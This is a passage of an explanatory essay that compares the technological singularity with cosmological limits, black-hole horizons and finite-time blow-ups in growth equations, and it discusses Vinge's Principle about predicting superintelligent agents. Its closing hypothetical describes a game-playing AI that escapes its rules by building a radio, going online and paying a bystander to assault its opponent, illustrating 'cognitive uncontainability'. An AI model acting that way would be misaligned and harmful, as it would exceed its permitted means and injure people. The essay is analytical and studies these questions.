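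Kant's diagnosis has held up better than his proofs. Broad (1955) points out that Kant argues for each side only by refuting the other. This works only if one of the two must be true, which Kant denied. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The illusions of theoretical reason*, he concluded that neither is true. Vanzo states in *Kant's Treatment of the Mathematical Antinomies in the First Critique* that the two claims contradict each other only if the world has a definite size. If it has none, both are false, just as someone who never owned a car has neither sold it nor kept it.

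Kant thought that nobody could ever encounter the world as a finished whole, because however far people look, there is always something further. His *Critique of Pure Reason* therefore recommends that, before looking for evidence to settle a question about that whole, people work out what would follow from a yes and what would follow from a no. If both results are nonsense, the question may rest on a "groundless presupposition".

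Kant wrote that people could not escape these questions "by complaints of the narrow limits of our reason". Reason had made up the idea of the whole world, he argued, so it ought to be able to find out what was wrong with that idea. In natural science, however, the objects do not depend on human concepts, so the key to a question may lie outside us, and scientists may have to put up with endless conjecture.

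### What physics did to the puzzles

The surface of the Earth has a finite area and no edge, and people can discover that it is curved without leaving it. On a flat plane, a circle with a radius of 10,000 kilometres has a circumference of about 62,800 kilometres. The equator has the same radius, measured along the ground from the North Pole, but its circumference is only about 40,000 kilometres. Circles further south are smaller, and they shrink to a point at the South Pole.

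Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity, general relativity, allows three-dimensional space to curve in the same way. In the simplest finite case, space has a volume of 2π²R³, where R is its radius of curvature, and a straight line returns to its starting point after a distance of 2πR. Archytas could stretch out his staff anywhere in such a space, but he was wrong to assume that each stretch would reach somewhere new, because a long enough staff would eventually reach him from behind. Kant's argument against a finite world fails too, because this space does not need a larger empty one around it. Astronomers don't know whether actual space is finite. If it is finite in this way, it has no edge for anything to lie beyond.

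Hawking (2005) explains in *The Origin of the Universe* that general relativity made time part of the universe, rather than a fixed background that runs on whether or not there is a universe. Asking about a time before the universe is therefore like asking for a point south of the South Pole.

Hawking and Roger Penrose showed that, if general relativity is correct, the universe began in a singularity of infinite density. The theory's equations break down there, so physicists can use them to work out how the universe developed afterwards, but not how it began. Most physicists conclude that the theory is incomplete. It leaves out quantum theory, which describes matter on very small scales and is needed for a universe about 10⁻³³ centimetres across.

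*The Beginning of Time* (Hawking, 1996) justifies treating time as beginning at the Big Bang on the grounds that no law would connect earlier events to anything after the singularity. Nobody could ever detect those events' effects, so physicists "may as well cut them out of the theory". This is more cautious than claiming that nothing came earlier, which a theory's breakdown at the first moment does not prove.

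Hawking and the physicist James Hartle then proposed a way to avoid the breakdown. In relativity without gravity, the separation s between two events comes from a formula in which time has the opposite sign from the three directions of space:

s² = x² + y² + z² − c²t²

Here c is the speed of light. Replacing t with the imaginary number iτ makes t² equal to −τ², and the formula becomes

s² = x² + y² + z² + c²τ²

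The quantity τ, which Hawking calls imaginary time, now behaves like a fourth direction in space. In the no-boundary proposal, space and imaginary time together are finite but have no edge, like the surface of the Earth but with two more dimensions. Latitude stands for time, and the size of the circle at each latitude stands for the size of the universe. The universe starts as a point at the South Pole, and the circles grow towards the north. The same laws hold at the pole as anywhere else, and nothing lies south of it.

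Hawking called this a hypothesis that observations could refute, and physicists still dispute it. In 1996 he inferred from it that the universe would eventually collapse again. By 2005 astronomers had found that the expansion was speeding up, and Hawking left open whether the universe would collapse. Some physicists prefer theories in which an earlier universe contracted and then bounced. If one of those theories is right, it makes sense to ask what came before the Big Bang, and the answer is that earlier universe.

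### Three ways a question can defeat people

The old puzzles are hard for different reasons. Asking what lies south of the South Pole means assuming, falsely, that something does. A finite space without an edge can be described in equations but not pictured; even Hawking, who worked with curved four-dimensional space, doubted that anyone could picture it. How the universe began is a good question, but general relativity cannot answer it because its equations break down at the beginning.

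The question "What will the world be like after an intelligence explosion?" presupposes that an intelligence explosion will happen. Asking what the world will be like *if* one happens removes that assumption. The question also presupposes that there will be a time afterwards, which is a safe assumption. If an intelligence explosion were over by 1 May 2040, 2 May would still follow, and there would either be people on Earth or not.

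Kant's test gives the same result. For example, the question of whether humans will still exist ten years after superintelligence arrives can be answered yes or no. Both answers describe possible worlds, and one of them will be true, except in borderline cases such as people who have partly merged with machines.

Some narrower questions may fail the test. Vinge wondered what would become of the self once minds could copy and merge pieces of themselves. It might then make no sense to ask how many individuals there were, just as nobody can say exactly how many clouds make up an overcast sky. Questions about wages, nations or crime might also stop making sense. This is the best reason to take the comparison with the edge of space seriously, since nobody knows which present concepts will still apply. But losing a concept only rules out the questions that depend on it. We could still ask how much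 electricity the computers use, for example, even if we could no longer ask how many people there are.

The comparison works better for picturing, but people can reason about such a world without a picture, as they do about the thousand-sided polygon.

The comparison works badly when it is about the failure of theories. Hooper makes a typical version of it in *From Planck's Wall to AI's Singularity*, a blog post for the Times of Israel. "Planck's wall" is the scale, about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres, below which general relativity and quantum theory no longer agree. Hooper likens it to the AI singularity because models fail beyond both and no instrument can help. He mentions the criticism that Planck's wall has a basis in physics while the singularity is speculative, but the more important difference is that physicists don't know which laws apply below the Planck scale. A superintelligent machine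 would run on electricity, give off heat and obey laws that physicists know well. People might be quite unable to work out what it would do, but they would lack facts and computing power rather than laws, as they do when they try to predict whether it will rain on a given day next year.

Theories about people are riskier to extend past an intelligence explosion than physical theories. Economists and political scientists based their theories on observations of human beings, so those theories may fail for other kinds of minds, much as general relativity fails at enormous densities. But the theory of heat can still hold if a theory of wages fails, whereas every law fails at once at the Big Bang singularity.

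### Ordinary dates

The main difference between the technological singularity and the cosmological puzzles is that the years after an intelligence explosion would be ordinary years. They would have dates, the same physical laws would hold, and someone or something might live through them and know what they were like, whereas nobody could ever report on a time before time. A forecast for 2060 will turn out right or wrong in 2060, even if no human is there to check it.

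In the *Critique of Pure Reason*, Kant allowed that the Moon might have inhabitants nobody had ever seen, meaning that people might come across them if their experience reached far enough. Astronauts later reached the Moon and found none. The world after superintelligence is much more like Kant's Moon than like a time before time began, because somebody could see it even though people today cannot.

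Present conditions would also affect what happened after an intelligence explosion, even if nobody could trace exactly how. The new minds would begin with machines, data and instructions from people or earlier systems, on a planet with the same rivers and copper deposits. On Hawking's account, by contrast, nothing that happened before the Big Bang singularity could affect what came out of it.

### The horizon and the singularity of a black hole

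Vinge's 1983 comparison with a black hole is more suitable than the comparison with the edge of space, because a black hole hides things that exist. But it confuses the event horizon, which is the black hole's boundary, with the singularity deeper in, where general relativity predicts infinite density and its equations fail.

The horizon of a black hole that does not spin has a radius of r = 2GM/c², where M is the mass and G is the constant that sets the strength of gravity. This comes to about three kilometres for each solar mass. Nothing solid marks the spot. A person who falls in feet first feels only the stretching that comes from gravity pulling harder on the feet than on the head. For a person of height L, the difference in acceleration is about 2GML/r³. Putting in the radius of the horizon gives

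c⁶L / (4G²M²)

so the heavier the black hole, the gentler the stretching at its horizon. At ten solar masses, a person two metres tall would face about 20 million times the Earth's gravity, and would die well before reaching the horizon. The black hole at the centre of the Milky Way has about four million solar masses, and there the stretching would be less than a thousandth of the Earth's gravity. According to general relativity, a person could cross that horizon without noticing. They would reach the singularity within about a minute.

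In "The Singularity", a chapter of *The Clock of the Long Now* (1999), Stewart Brand quotes Hawking's remark that at a black hole's singularity "our ability to predict the future would break down". Brand then describes how people treat events beyond an imagined event horizon as unknowable. In physics, though, prediction breaks down at the singularity, and no signal from there gets out past the horizon. Astronomers can therefore predict the orbits of stars around a black hole without knowing what happens at its centre.

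In classical general relativity, the phrase "after the singularity" makes no sense for a black hole. The singularity lies in the future of everything that has fallen past the horizon, and time ends there. People who ask about the technological singularity, however, want to know what comes after it.

The event horizon comparison does little to support the objection to forecasting beyond the singularity, because an event horizon only blocks signals. No signal from the future can reach people today, whether from next Tuesday or from 2060, yet people still forecast parts of the future from present conditions and known laws.

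Ray Kurzweil kept the image and drew a hopeful conclusion from it in the epilogue to *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He asked how brains limited to between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁹ calculations a second could imagine what a civilisation capable of 10⁶⁰ would be thinking and doing in 2099. He answered that people have drawn conclusions about black holes by thinking about them, without having been inside one, and can gain meaningful insights into the singularity in the same way. He also denied that his singularity involves anything infinite, and put the limit for the whole universe at about 10⁹⁰ calculations a second. He thought the singularities of physics were finite too, because quantum theory rules out a point of infinite density.

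Kurzweil is right that people can learn about a place they cannot enter. But physicists who study black holes have two advantages. Their theory has passed many tests, and a black hole that has settled down is one of the simplest objects in that theory, since its mass, spin and electric charge are enough to describe it from outside. Nobody has a theory of that quality for societies of minds, and describing such a society would take far more than three numbers.

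### The view from outside and the view from inside

An astronaut falling into a black hole and a distant observer disagree about how long the fall takes. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) draws a similar contrast between insiders and outsiders in an intelligence explosion. The insiders are software minds that live in a simulated world and take part in the explosion, while the outsiders are biological humans who watch it.

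If the insiders' computers keep getting more efficient without taking up more matter, the outsiders can at first record what goes on and study it in slow motion, falling further and further behind. Eventually their recording equipment can't keep up, and they can measure only coarse properties such as heat. The insiders could send them information slowly enough to digest, but a human brain can take in only so much. Hutter adds that an efficient society has good reasons to compress its information, and that perfectly compressed information looks exactly like random noise. Watching the insiders may become like watching a black hole from a safe distance. The outsiders would see an interesting physical process but no longer recognise it as a society. If the computers instead take up more and more matter, the outsiders have to compete with them for resources and may only be able to flee.

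Life inside could seem quite normal, because the inhabitants would notice no change if the extra computing power sped up their minds and their simulated surroundings equally. At a thousand times normal speed, a simulated year would take less than nine hours outside, but it would still feel like a year. Inhabitants who could observe the outside world would see it slow down. If the speed-up continued without limit, the inhabitants could live through an endless future in a finite amount of outside time.

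Hutter notes that this is the reverse of what happens at a black hole. An astronaut falling in reaches the singularity in a finite time by their own watch, while a distant observer sees them move slower and slower and never quite disappear. In an unlimited speed-up, outsiders would therefore see the critical moment arrive on a particular day, and time would continue for them afterwards. Hutter expects the laws of physics to prevent an unlimited speed-up.

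He concludes that an intelligence explosion might be unobservable, because insiders may notice nothing and outsiders may see only noise. He admits that his scenarios are caricatures, and the result depends heavily on their details. If the insiders' minds speed up but their surroundings don't, they have more time to think about each observation and may well notice the change. Outsiders might also see more than noise if the insiders want them to, since a society that compresses its records can unpack some of them for visitors. Still, his contrast between insiders and outsiders makes it hard to call the singularity unimaginable without saying for whom.

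Alexander Chislenko, who wrote about the future of technology, had suggested a name that takes account of this. In a comment that Hanson collected in 1998, he said he preferred "Concept Horizon" to "Singularity" because a horizon implies an observer, can have many points of entry, and keeps moving away. He pointed out that every prediction comes from an observer who estimates particular quantities for a certain time ahead. He thought the singularity had already arrived for most people, because they had no useful model of how civilisation was changing. Even so, the black-hole image persisted. When Chislenko (1998) announced the publication of the comments in *Singularity Discussion in Extropy Online*, he quoted a description of the singularity as "a black hole in the Extropian worldview", the Extropians being a movement of technological optimists.

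Chislenko's horizon is more like the horizon at sea than the horizon of a black hole. The sea horizon is about five kilometres away for a person standing on a beach, and about 36 from a cliff a hundred metres high. It moves with the observer, and a ship that crosses it is still on ordinary water. Observers outside a black hole can't push its horizon back by moving. Chislenko expected large research groups to see further than individuals because they would have better models of the whole system. Brand feared an unequal version of this, in which only people near the leading edge of technology could understand the world.

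A moving horizon can also come closer. Suppose people can foresee a certain amount of change, which takes twenty years at the present pace. If change became ten times faster, the same amount would take two years, and people would have a tenth of the time to prepare for it.

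## What an infinity in a growth equation means

In some equations for accelerating progress, a quantity becomes infinite on a definite date. That date is a mathematical singularity, the most literal sense of the word in "technological singularity". The infinity seems to support the visualisation objection, since nobody can picture an infinite intelligence. Whether it does depends on how it arises in the equation and which quantity becomes infinite.

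### How a curve reaches infinity

Let A be some measure of what AI systems can do, and suppose that its rate of growth depends on its present level:

dA/dt = kAʳ

The constant k sets the pace, and the exponent r sets how strongly existing progress speeds up further progress. If r is 0, A grows by the same amount every month. If r is ½, A grows roughly with the square of time, but each doubling takes longer than the one before. If r is 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes equally long. If r is greater than 1, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the last one took, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time.

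To find the date, divide both sides by Aʳ and add up the time from the starting level A₀. For any r other than 1, the time needed to reach level A is

t = (A₀¹⁻ʳ − A¹⁻ʳ) / ((r − 1)k)

When r is greater than 1, A¹⁻ʳ shrinks towards zero as A grows. However high the level, the time needed to reach it therefore stays below

t* = 1 / ((r − 1)g)

where g = kA₀ʳ⁻¹ is the proportional growth rate at the start. The level at any earlier time is

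A(t) = A₀ / (1 − t/t*)^(1/(r − 1))

*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) works through an example with r = 1.39 and a starting rate that would double A in 4.5 months if it stayed constant. The starting rate g is 0.154 per month (the natural logarithm of 2, divided by 4.5), so t* is 1/(0.39 × 0.154), or 16.65 months. Because growth speeds up from the first day, the first doubling takes 3.94 months, and each later doubling takes about 0.76 times as long as the one before.

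| Share of the 16.65 months gone | Time left | Level of A compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8.3 months | 6 times |
| 90% | 1.7 months | 370 times |
| 99% | 5 days | 134,000 times |
| 99.9% | 12 hours | 49 million times |

Every level in the table is finite, and so is any level anyone could add to it. With r = 1.39, the formula gives no real number for any time after t*, so it contains no forecast for that period, whether of infinitely capable AI or of anything else.

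### Where the exponent comes from

The figure of 1.39 comes from economics. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe a loop in which better AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, and the larger workforce produces better systems. To put numbers on it, they use an equation in which research effort E produces new ideas:

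dA/dt = A^(1 − β) × E^λ

Here λ measures how much a larger workforce speeds up research, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research, better software lets the same computers run more AI researchers, so E grows in proportion to A. The total exponent on A is then 1 + λ − β. The central estimates, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, give a total exponent of 1.39.

A becomes infinite only if λ is larger than β, and nobody knows either number well. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) describes a standard version of the equation in which λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. With λ = 1 and the same β, the exponent would be 0.99, and A would grow with about the hundredth power of time, which is very fast but never infinite.

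One estimate that Li and colleagues cite has a 90% range for the ratio of λ to β that runs from 0.727 to 2.094. They turned this range into a probability distribution and found a 74% chance that the ratio is above 1. If it is, the median wait for the infinity is 17.3 months, but there is a 15% chance of waiting more than five years and a 7% chance of waiting more than ten. The average wait is a second infinity in the same model. Every possible wait is finite, but t* grows without limit as r gets close to 1, and very long waits are common enough to make the average infinite.

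### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

Raising A to a power is only one way to write down a feedback. Ord replaces it with any positive function f, so that dA/dt = f(A). Climbing a small step dA takes a time of dA/f(A), so the time needed to climb from A₀ all the way up is

t* = ∫ dA / f(A), taken from A₀ to infinity

If this sum is finite, A becomes infinite on a definite date. If the sum is infinite, there is no such date.

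The test shows that growth can outrun every exponential without reaching infinity at a finite date, which cannot happen in the power equation. With f(A) = A log A, growth outruns every exponential because the proportional growth rate, log A, keeps rising. But log A itself grows only exponentially, so it is finite at every date, and so is A. If A starts at 10, it is about 10^2.7 after one unit of time, 10^20 after three and 10^22,026 after ten. With f(A) = A(log A)², however, the sum is finite and A reaches infinity at a finite date.

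A log A could describe a real process. If A is the number of AI researchers, and each one becomes a little more productive as the others share their results, total progress might be proportional to A log A. Ord found that Kurzweil had already preferred this form in 2003, partly because it avoids the infinity. It is still a narrow case, since it would no longer hold if ideas got even slightly harder to find.

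Ord's more important argument is about how long each round of improvement takes. In a differential equation, every tiny gain in A helps with the next one immediately, but real AI systems have to be designed, trained and put to work before they can help build their successors. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time. If it never falls below some minimum, only finitely many rounds can finish before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so A is still finite on that date, however large the gains are.

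Growth therefore reaches infinity only if all the rounds together take a finite time and their gains add up to an infinite total. Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, gave an example in 1985. If the first doubling of computer speed takes two years, and each doubling makes the AIs doing the research work twice as fast, the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, so that infinitely many doublings take four years in total.

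Whether growth reaches infinity in a finite time depends almost entirely on how quickly the rounds shorten. If the nth round takes 1/n years, the total time is infinite because 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ... grows without limit, so even enormous gains in each round will not produce an infinity by any finite date. If the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years, the total time is finite, and a gain of only 1/n per round is enough to produce an infinity.

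Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI system might rewrite the software around itself in seconds, but this is a small part of what makes it better at research. Training a new model takes months, and developing a new way to print chips can take decades. He finds it plausible instead that growth speeds up while AI shortens the generations, settles into a much faster exponential once they can't get any shorter, and finally levels off. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) supports part of this with a different model, in which the length of the development cycle limits the feedback once research is fast enough.

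Measurements of growth so far can't settle whether it will reach infinity at a finite date. If A grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, and the growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, A follows roughly e^(0.05t²), which is finite at every date. Whether A reaches infinity by some date depends on the whole course of the feedback, including its future, and any record covers only part of that course.

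### Random timing and delay

In the smooth equation, A becomes infinite on a single date, 16.65 months after the start. Li and colleagues replaced smooth growth with separate improvements that arrive at random times. Each improvement multiplies A by the same factor, and improvements come more often as A rises. If r is above 1, A still becomes infinite with certainty, but the date has a probability distribution whose width depends on how large the improvements are.

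| Effect of each improvement on A | Average time to infinity | Middle 90% of cases | Chance within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 1% | 16.7 months | 15.5 to 17.9 months | almost none |
| Adds 10% | 17.0 months | 13.4 to 21.0 months | 0.7% |
| Doubles it | 19.0 months | 9.7 to 31.9 months | 14% |
| Multiplies it by ten | 25.2 months | 6.9 to 57.0 months | 20% |

Many small improvements average out, but a few large ones do not. Nobody knows which row is closest to real AI research, because it isn't clear what counts as one improvement.

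In this model, the uncertainty in a forecast shrinks in days as the event gets closer, but it stays the same fraction of the time left. After each improvement, all the later waiting times shrink by the same factor, so the remaining wait is a scaled-down copy of the original one. When improvements double A, the standard deviation is always 37% of the expected time left, which is about seven months with 19 months to go and about seven days with 19 days to go. This assumes that the forecaster already knows the exponent and the size of the improvements, so a real forecaster could still improve the forecast by learning about those.

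Even noticing the acceleration could take most of the available time. Li and colleagues imagined an observer who knows the starting rate and must decide, with at most a 5% risk of error either way, whether growth is speeding up as in the model or is steadily exponential. If each improvement raises A by 1%, the observer needs 130 of them, which take about 6.6 months and leave ten months on average. If each improvement doubles A, nine are enough but take 17.3 months, leaving only 1.7.

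The infinity disappears when Li and colleagues add a delay. Suppose an improvement joins the research workforce only after three months. The workforce over the next three months then depends on the level of A over the previous three, which was finite, so A is still finite at the end. The same reasoning applies to every three-month period after that. Any fixed delay has this effect, even one second, provided that all the feedback from the workforce passes through it.

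The remaining growth is still fast. With a three-month delay and the same estimates, the number of digits in A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months, so a thousandfold gain becomes a millionfold gain after one doubling and a trillionfold gain after two.

### An explosion across the economy

The examples so far concern only AI software. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy with several research sectors and two feedback loops. In the first, progress in one sector makes research in the others more productive, as when better chips help software researchers. In the second, higher output pays for more research. The growing difficulty of finding new ideas works against both loops. Growth becomes faster than exponential if the loops together are strong enough to overcome that difficulty.

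In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues assumed that AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. The result was a singularity within six years. This forecast is conditional on that level of automation, and the simulation is not evidence that AI will reach it by any particular date.

Charles Jones, the economist who introduced the equation for ideas that get harder to find, is more doubtful about speed. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he compares production to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. Computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. Growth speeds up only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the links, which delays the large gains. Davidson and colleagues reply in effect that bottlenecks do not overturn their result if automation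 advances fast enough. They therefore disagree about how quickly the last human tasks will disappear, which the growth equation cannot settle because that speed is one of its inputs.

### Friday, 13 November 2026

One predicted date for an infinity has already passed. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. As Willms explains in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, they fitted the equation dN/dt = aN¹⁺ᵏ and found that k was about 1. This is the growth equation with r close to 2, so each doubling of the population takes half of the time left before the infinity. The best fit put the infinity at 2026.87, or Friday, 13 November 2026, give or take five and a half years.

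The idea behind the equation was reasonable. People can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population may be better at overcoming the hazards that hold its growth back. The equation's predictions were also accurate for a while. In 1994, halfway to the date when it predicted an infinite population, the actual population was slightly larger than predicted.

The formula and the actual population diverged around 2000, according to *End of the world in 2026?*. The formula gives nearly 27 billion people for 2020, when there were about 7.8 billion. On 13 November 2026 there were a little over eight billion. The same page attributes the error to the model's lack of any limit on resources. But population growth slowed mainly because women had fewer children as they gained schooling, contraception and a better chance that each child would survive, rather than because food or space ran out.

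Von Foerster would not have been surprised that the date passed quietly. According to Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.*, he did not really believe the population would become infinite, and used the equation to draw attention to his argument that people should control population growth.

The infinity was still informative, because a planet cannot hold infinitely many people. Anyone who accepted the fit in 1960 could conclude that the pattern of the past two thousand years would break before late 2026. They could not tell from the equation what would break it, or that it would break a quarter of a century early. The date was also less certain than it looked. *End of the world in 2026?* reports that a curve with a slightly different exponent and its infinity around 2100 also fits reasonably well.

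If A can't be infinite, the date at which a model of AI progress makes A infinite is the latest date by which the model must have stopped applying. Chan and colleagues treat the infinity in their equation as a breakdown of the model, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects the infinity to happen. He adds that the equation may still be useful before then, just as an exponential can describe the early growth of bacteria in a dish that will eventually fill up.

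### Water that moves infinitely fast

The Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how liquids and gases move, are a better-tested case. Mathematicians had long wondered whether a smooth flow could develop an infinite speed in a finite time. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Li and colleagues note that the proof does not cover a fluid with no outside force.

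Real water will never move infinitely fast. The equations assume that water can't be compressed, which is a poor approximation near the speed of sound in water, about 1,500 metres a second. They also treat water as continuous, although it consists of molecules. If a real flow began to follow the mathematical one, the equations would stop describing it accurately before its speed became infinite.

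The older Euler equations, which leave out viscosity (a fluid's internal friction), can also produce infinities. A researcher quoted in the Physics World article *Neural networks discover unstable singularities in fluid systems* connects this to the smallest scales, where viscosity becomes important. The Navier–Stokes equations include viscosity, but OpenAI's proof shows that this does not rule out an infinity when an outside force acts on the fluid.

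A possible infinity in some special flow described by the Navier-Stokes equations does not invalidate engineers' calculations of the air around a wing. Cook points out in *Navier-Stokes in the news* that people have solved the equations numerically for decades, and that the famous problem about them concerned theoretical properties of little practical interest.

The comparison with AI has a limit, though. Physicists trusted the fluid equations and needed a very hard proof to find out whether they could blow up. The growth equation for AI progress produces an infinity after a few lines of algebra, but it is doubtful whether that equation describes anything. When the fluid equations fail, physicists can use the physics of molecules instead, whereas nobody has a tested theory of research by machines to replace the growth equation.

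### What would be infinite

In most of these models, A measures how much research a given amount of computing power can do, not intelligence. Ord therefore calls the result an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion, and says that we still lack a model of an actual intelligence explosion. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that such models treat many weak researchers as equal to one strong one. This implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models.

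If A went to infinity in such a model, there would be an unlimited supply of researchers of a familiar kind. This is close to what Vinge called weak superhumanity, and he did not think it made the future unknowable. People may be unable to foresee what so many researchers would discover, but they can imagine a very large research institute.

Some measures can become infinite in real life without anything strange happening. Ord's example is the average time a system works before it makes a mistake. If its success rate on some kind of task rises to 100% by a certain day, that average becomes infinite on that day, but only because the system now always gets the answer right. Ord compares this to the horizon of a black hole, where an early description contained an infinity that turned out to come from the choice of coordinates.

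Changing the scale does not always remove an infinity. If A goes to infinity, so does its logarithm, only more slowly. But a score that can't exceed 100% stays finite however large A gets, and other abilities that A does not measure may stay finite too. An AI system with unlimited computing power might still do badly at work whose quality nobody can check, because it would have nothing to train on.

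So an infinity is neither necessary nor sufficient to make a future unimaginable. Suppose people can no longer imagine what AI can do once A has grown a thousandfold. In the smooth example, this happens a little over 15.5 months after the start, more than a month before the infinity, and nothing special happens to the curve at that point. A also grows a thousandfold in cases with no infinity, including growth with a three-month delay, A log A, and an ordinary exponential that runs for ten doublings. Where any limit to human imagination lies would depend on human minds and on what the machines can do, and neither appears in the equation.

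Speed is a more serious problem, because it leaves people little time to understand one change before the next. In the smooth example, A rises from 370 to 134,000 times its starting level in about six and a half weeks. But the same problem can arise without an infinity, or even faster-than-exponential growth. As Ord points out, if AI made research ten times faster and the curve otherwise kept its shape, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old human pace.

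## Two arguments that the future cannot be predicted past superintelligence

The unpredictability thesis holds that nobody can know what the world will be like after superintelligence, however long they study the question. This is a stronger claim than saying that change will be fast, because speed alone only gives people less time to keep up. Of the two main arguments for the thesis, one rests on the new minds being smarter than the forecaster, and the other on their discovering things nobody knows yet.

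### Predicting a better chess player

If you could predict exactly which move Deep Blue would make in any chess position, you could make those moves yourself and play as well as it did. You don't play that well, so there must be positions in which you can't predict its move.

Arbital, a website that explains ideas in mathematics and AI, uses the name Vinge's Principle for the general rule that a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one in any domain too complicated for perfect play. The rule doesn't cover tic-tac-toe, because anybody can learn the best move in every position, so even a superintelligence would have no better moves to surprise them with.

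The principle rules out predicting every move, but you may still predict most of them. When Deep Blue has only one legal way out of check, a beginner knows what it will play. A club player might guess three moves out of four and lose because of the fourth. The principle also applies only to prediction without help. Someone with a copy of the program, running on the same hardware with the same settings, could learn its moves in advance, but they could also use the copy to play as well as Deep Blue.

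The principle applies to moves, not to results. Deep Blue's programmers could no longer predict its moves once they had made it better at chess than they were. They still knew that it would try to win, because they had written the rule by which it chose between positions. As they made it stronger, they became less able to predict its next move and more able to predict how the game would end, a combination called Vingean uncertainty.

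Chess ratings show how far apart the two kinds of prediction can be. In the Elo system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, a player whose rating is d points higher than the opponent's has an expected score per game of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0.

| Rating lead | Expected score of the stronger player | Points the weaker player can expect from 100 games |
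|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 50 |
| 200 | 0.76 | 24 |
| 400 | 0.91 | 9 |
| 800 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 1,200 | 0.999 | 0.1 |

Every 400 points of rating lead multiplies the ratio between the two players' expected scores by ten. With a 400-point lead, the ratio is 10 to 1, so the stronger player expects about 0.91 points per game. With an 800-point lead, the ratio is 100 to 1 and the stronger player expects about 0.99. Longer contests are more predictable. If no game ends in a draw and the games don't affect one another, a player with a 400-point lead fails to win a ten-game match about once in 950 matches.

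Predicting the moves is much harder. Someone who guessed each of the stronger player's moves with 90% accuracy, which is better than most people could do, would get all 40 moves of a game right about 1.5% of the time. At 50% accuracy, they would get them all right about once in a trillion games.

The formula contains no information about chess, so a person who doesn't know how a knight moves could use it to forecast a match between two strangers from their ratings. But ratings come from past games, and a superintelligence would have no record of contests with humanity. People would have to estimate its lead from other evidence, without help from the formula.

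### Surprising moves and random moves

Being unsure what a strong player will do is different from facing a random one. Suppose you assign a probability to every legal move before each of Deep Blue's turns, and a second machine, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random with exactly those probabilities. You would be just as unsure about RandomBlue's next move as about Deep Blue's, but you would expect to lose to Deep Blue and might well beat RandomBlue. If you gave Deep Blue's actual choice a 50% chance each time, RandomBlue would make the same choice only about half the time, and some of its other moves would be blunders.

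You can assign two players the same probability of making each move but different chances of winning, because you can't work out where the moves lead. A forecaster with unlimited computing power could follow every line of play to its end, see which of the odd-looking moves were good, and give those a higher probability for Deep Blue. You can't do this, so you have to express your belief that Deep Blue plays well separately, as a prediction about the result.

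The same belief changes how you react to a surprise. If Deep Blue makes a strange move, you assume the move is good for a reason you missed, whereas you would assume the same move from RandomBlue was just a bad one picked at random.

The assumption that a superior mind's odd actions are deliberate is usually right, but it can mislead even an expert. An observer who always makes it has no way to notice when that mind has broken down. According to Nate Silver's *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), a bug made Deep Blue play a random move near the end of its first game against Garry Kasparov in 1997. Kasparov won that game but took the move as a sign that the machine could calculate extraordinarily far ahead, and he went on to lose the match.

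### Unknown goals and unknown rules

It is easy to predict who will win at chess because everybody knows what both players want and which moves are allowed. If either were unknown, the result would be uncertain too.

Suppose a grandmaster wants a small child to win. The Elo formula gives the child almost no chance, and the child will win anyway. Likewise, someone who knew only that a superintelligence was very good at getting what it wanted could predict that it would succeed, but not what it would succeed at. (Whether people could find out its goals in advance is a separate matter.)

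Even if we know a machine's goal, we can predict only the outcome that the goal specifies. Yampolskiy (2019) points out in *Unpredictability of AI* that there are infinitely many paths to any desirable state of the world, and that most of them have bad side effects. A machine with the goal of ending malaria might develop a vaccine, wipe out the mosquitoes that carry the disease, or move everybody out of the tropics. The forecast that malaria will end would be correct in each case, but it wouldn't tell people in the tropics whether they would have to move. Chess doesn't raise this problem because only the result of the game matters, not how many pawns are left.

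The result also depends on the opponent. When two players are equally strong, each has an expected score of 0.5, however good they are. So if several superintelligences with opposed goals competed, an observer could be quite sure that each was far more capable than any human and still have no idea which would win. Intelligence also does not help with some goals, such as picking the winning number on a fair roulette wheel.

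Even a surprising move by Deep Blue is one of a few dozen legal moves, all of which its opponent could have listed. Nobody has such a list outside games. An agent is cognitively uncontainable if people can't think of all the strategies it might use.

Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* explains a strong version of this with an example from the eleventh century. Someone who wanted to cool a house then would have understood a plan to run river water over its surfaces, but would not have recognised a sketch of an air conditioner as a good plan. An air conditioner works because a liquid takes in heat when it evaporates at low pressure and gives it off when a pump compresses the vapour, which nobody knew at the time. An agent is strongly uncontainable if it can win with options that people couldn't have invented and wouldn't understand if they glimpsed them.

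An agent can be uncontainable without being smarter than people. A fairly stupid program may search among possibilities that people find hard to explore and come up with something nobody expected. Simple rules don't guarantee that a smart agent is containable either, because every game takes place in the real world, where many more moves are possible. A perfect tic-tac-toe machine can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategy, unless it turns some of its transistors into a radio, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander 20,000 dollars to punch its opponent.

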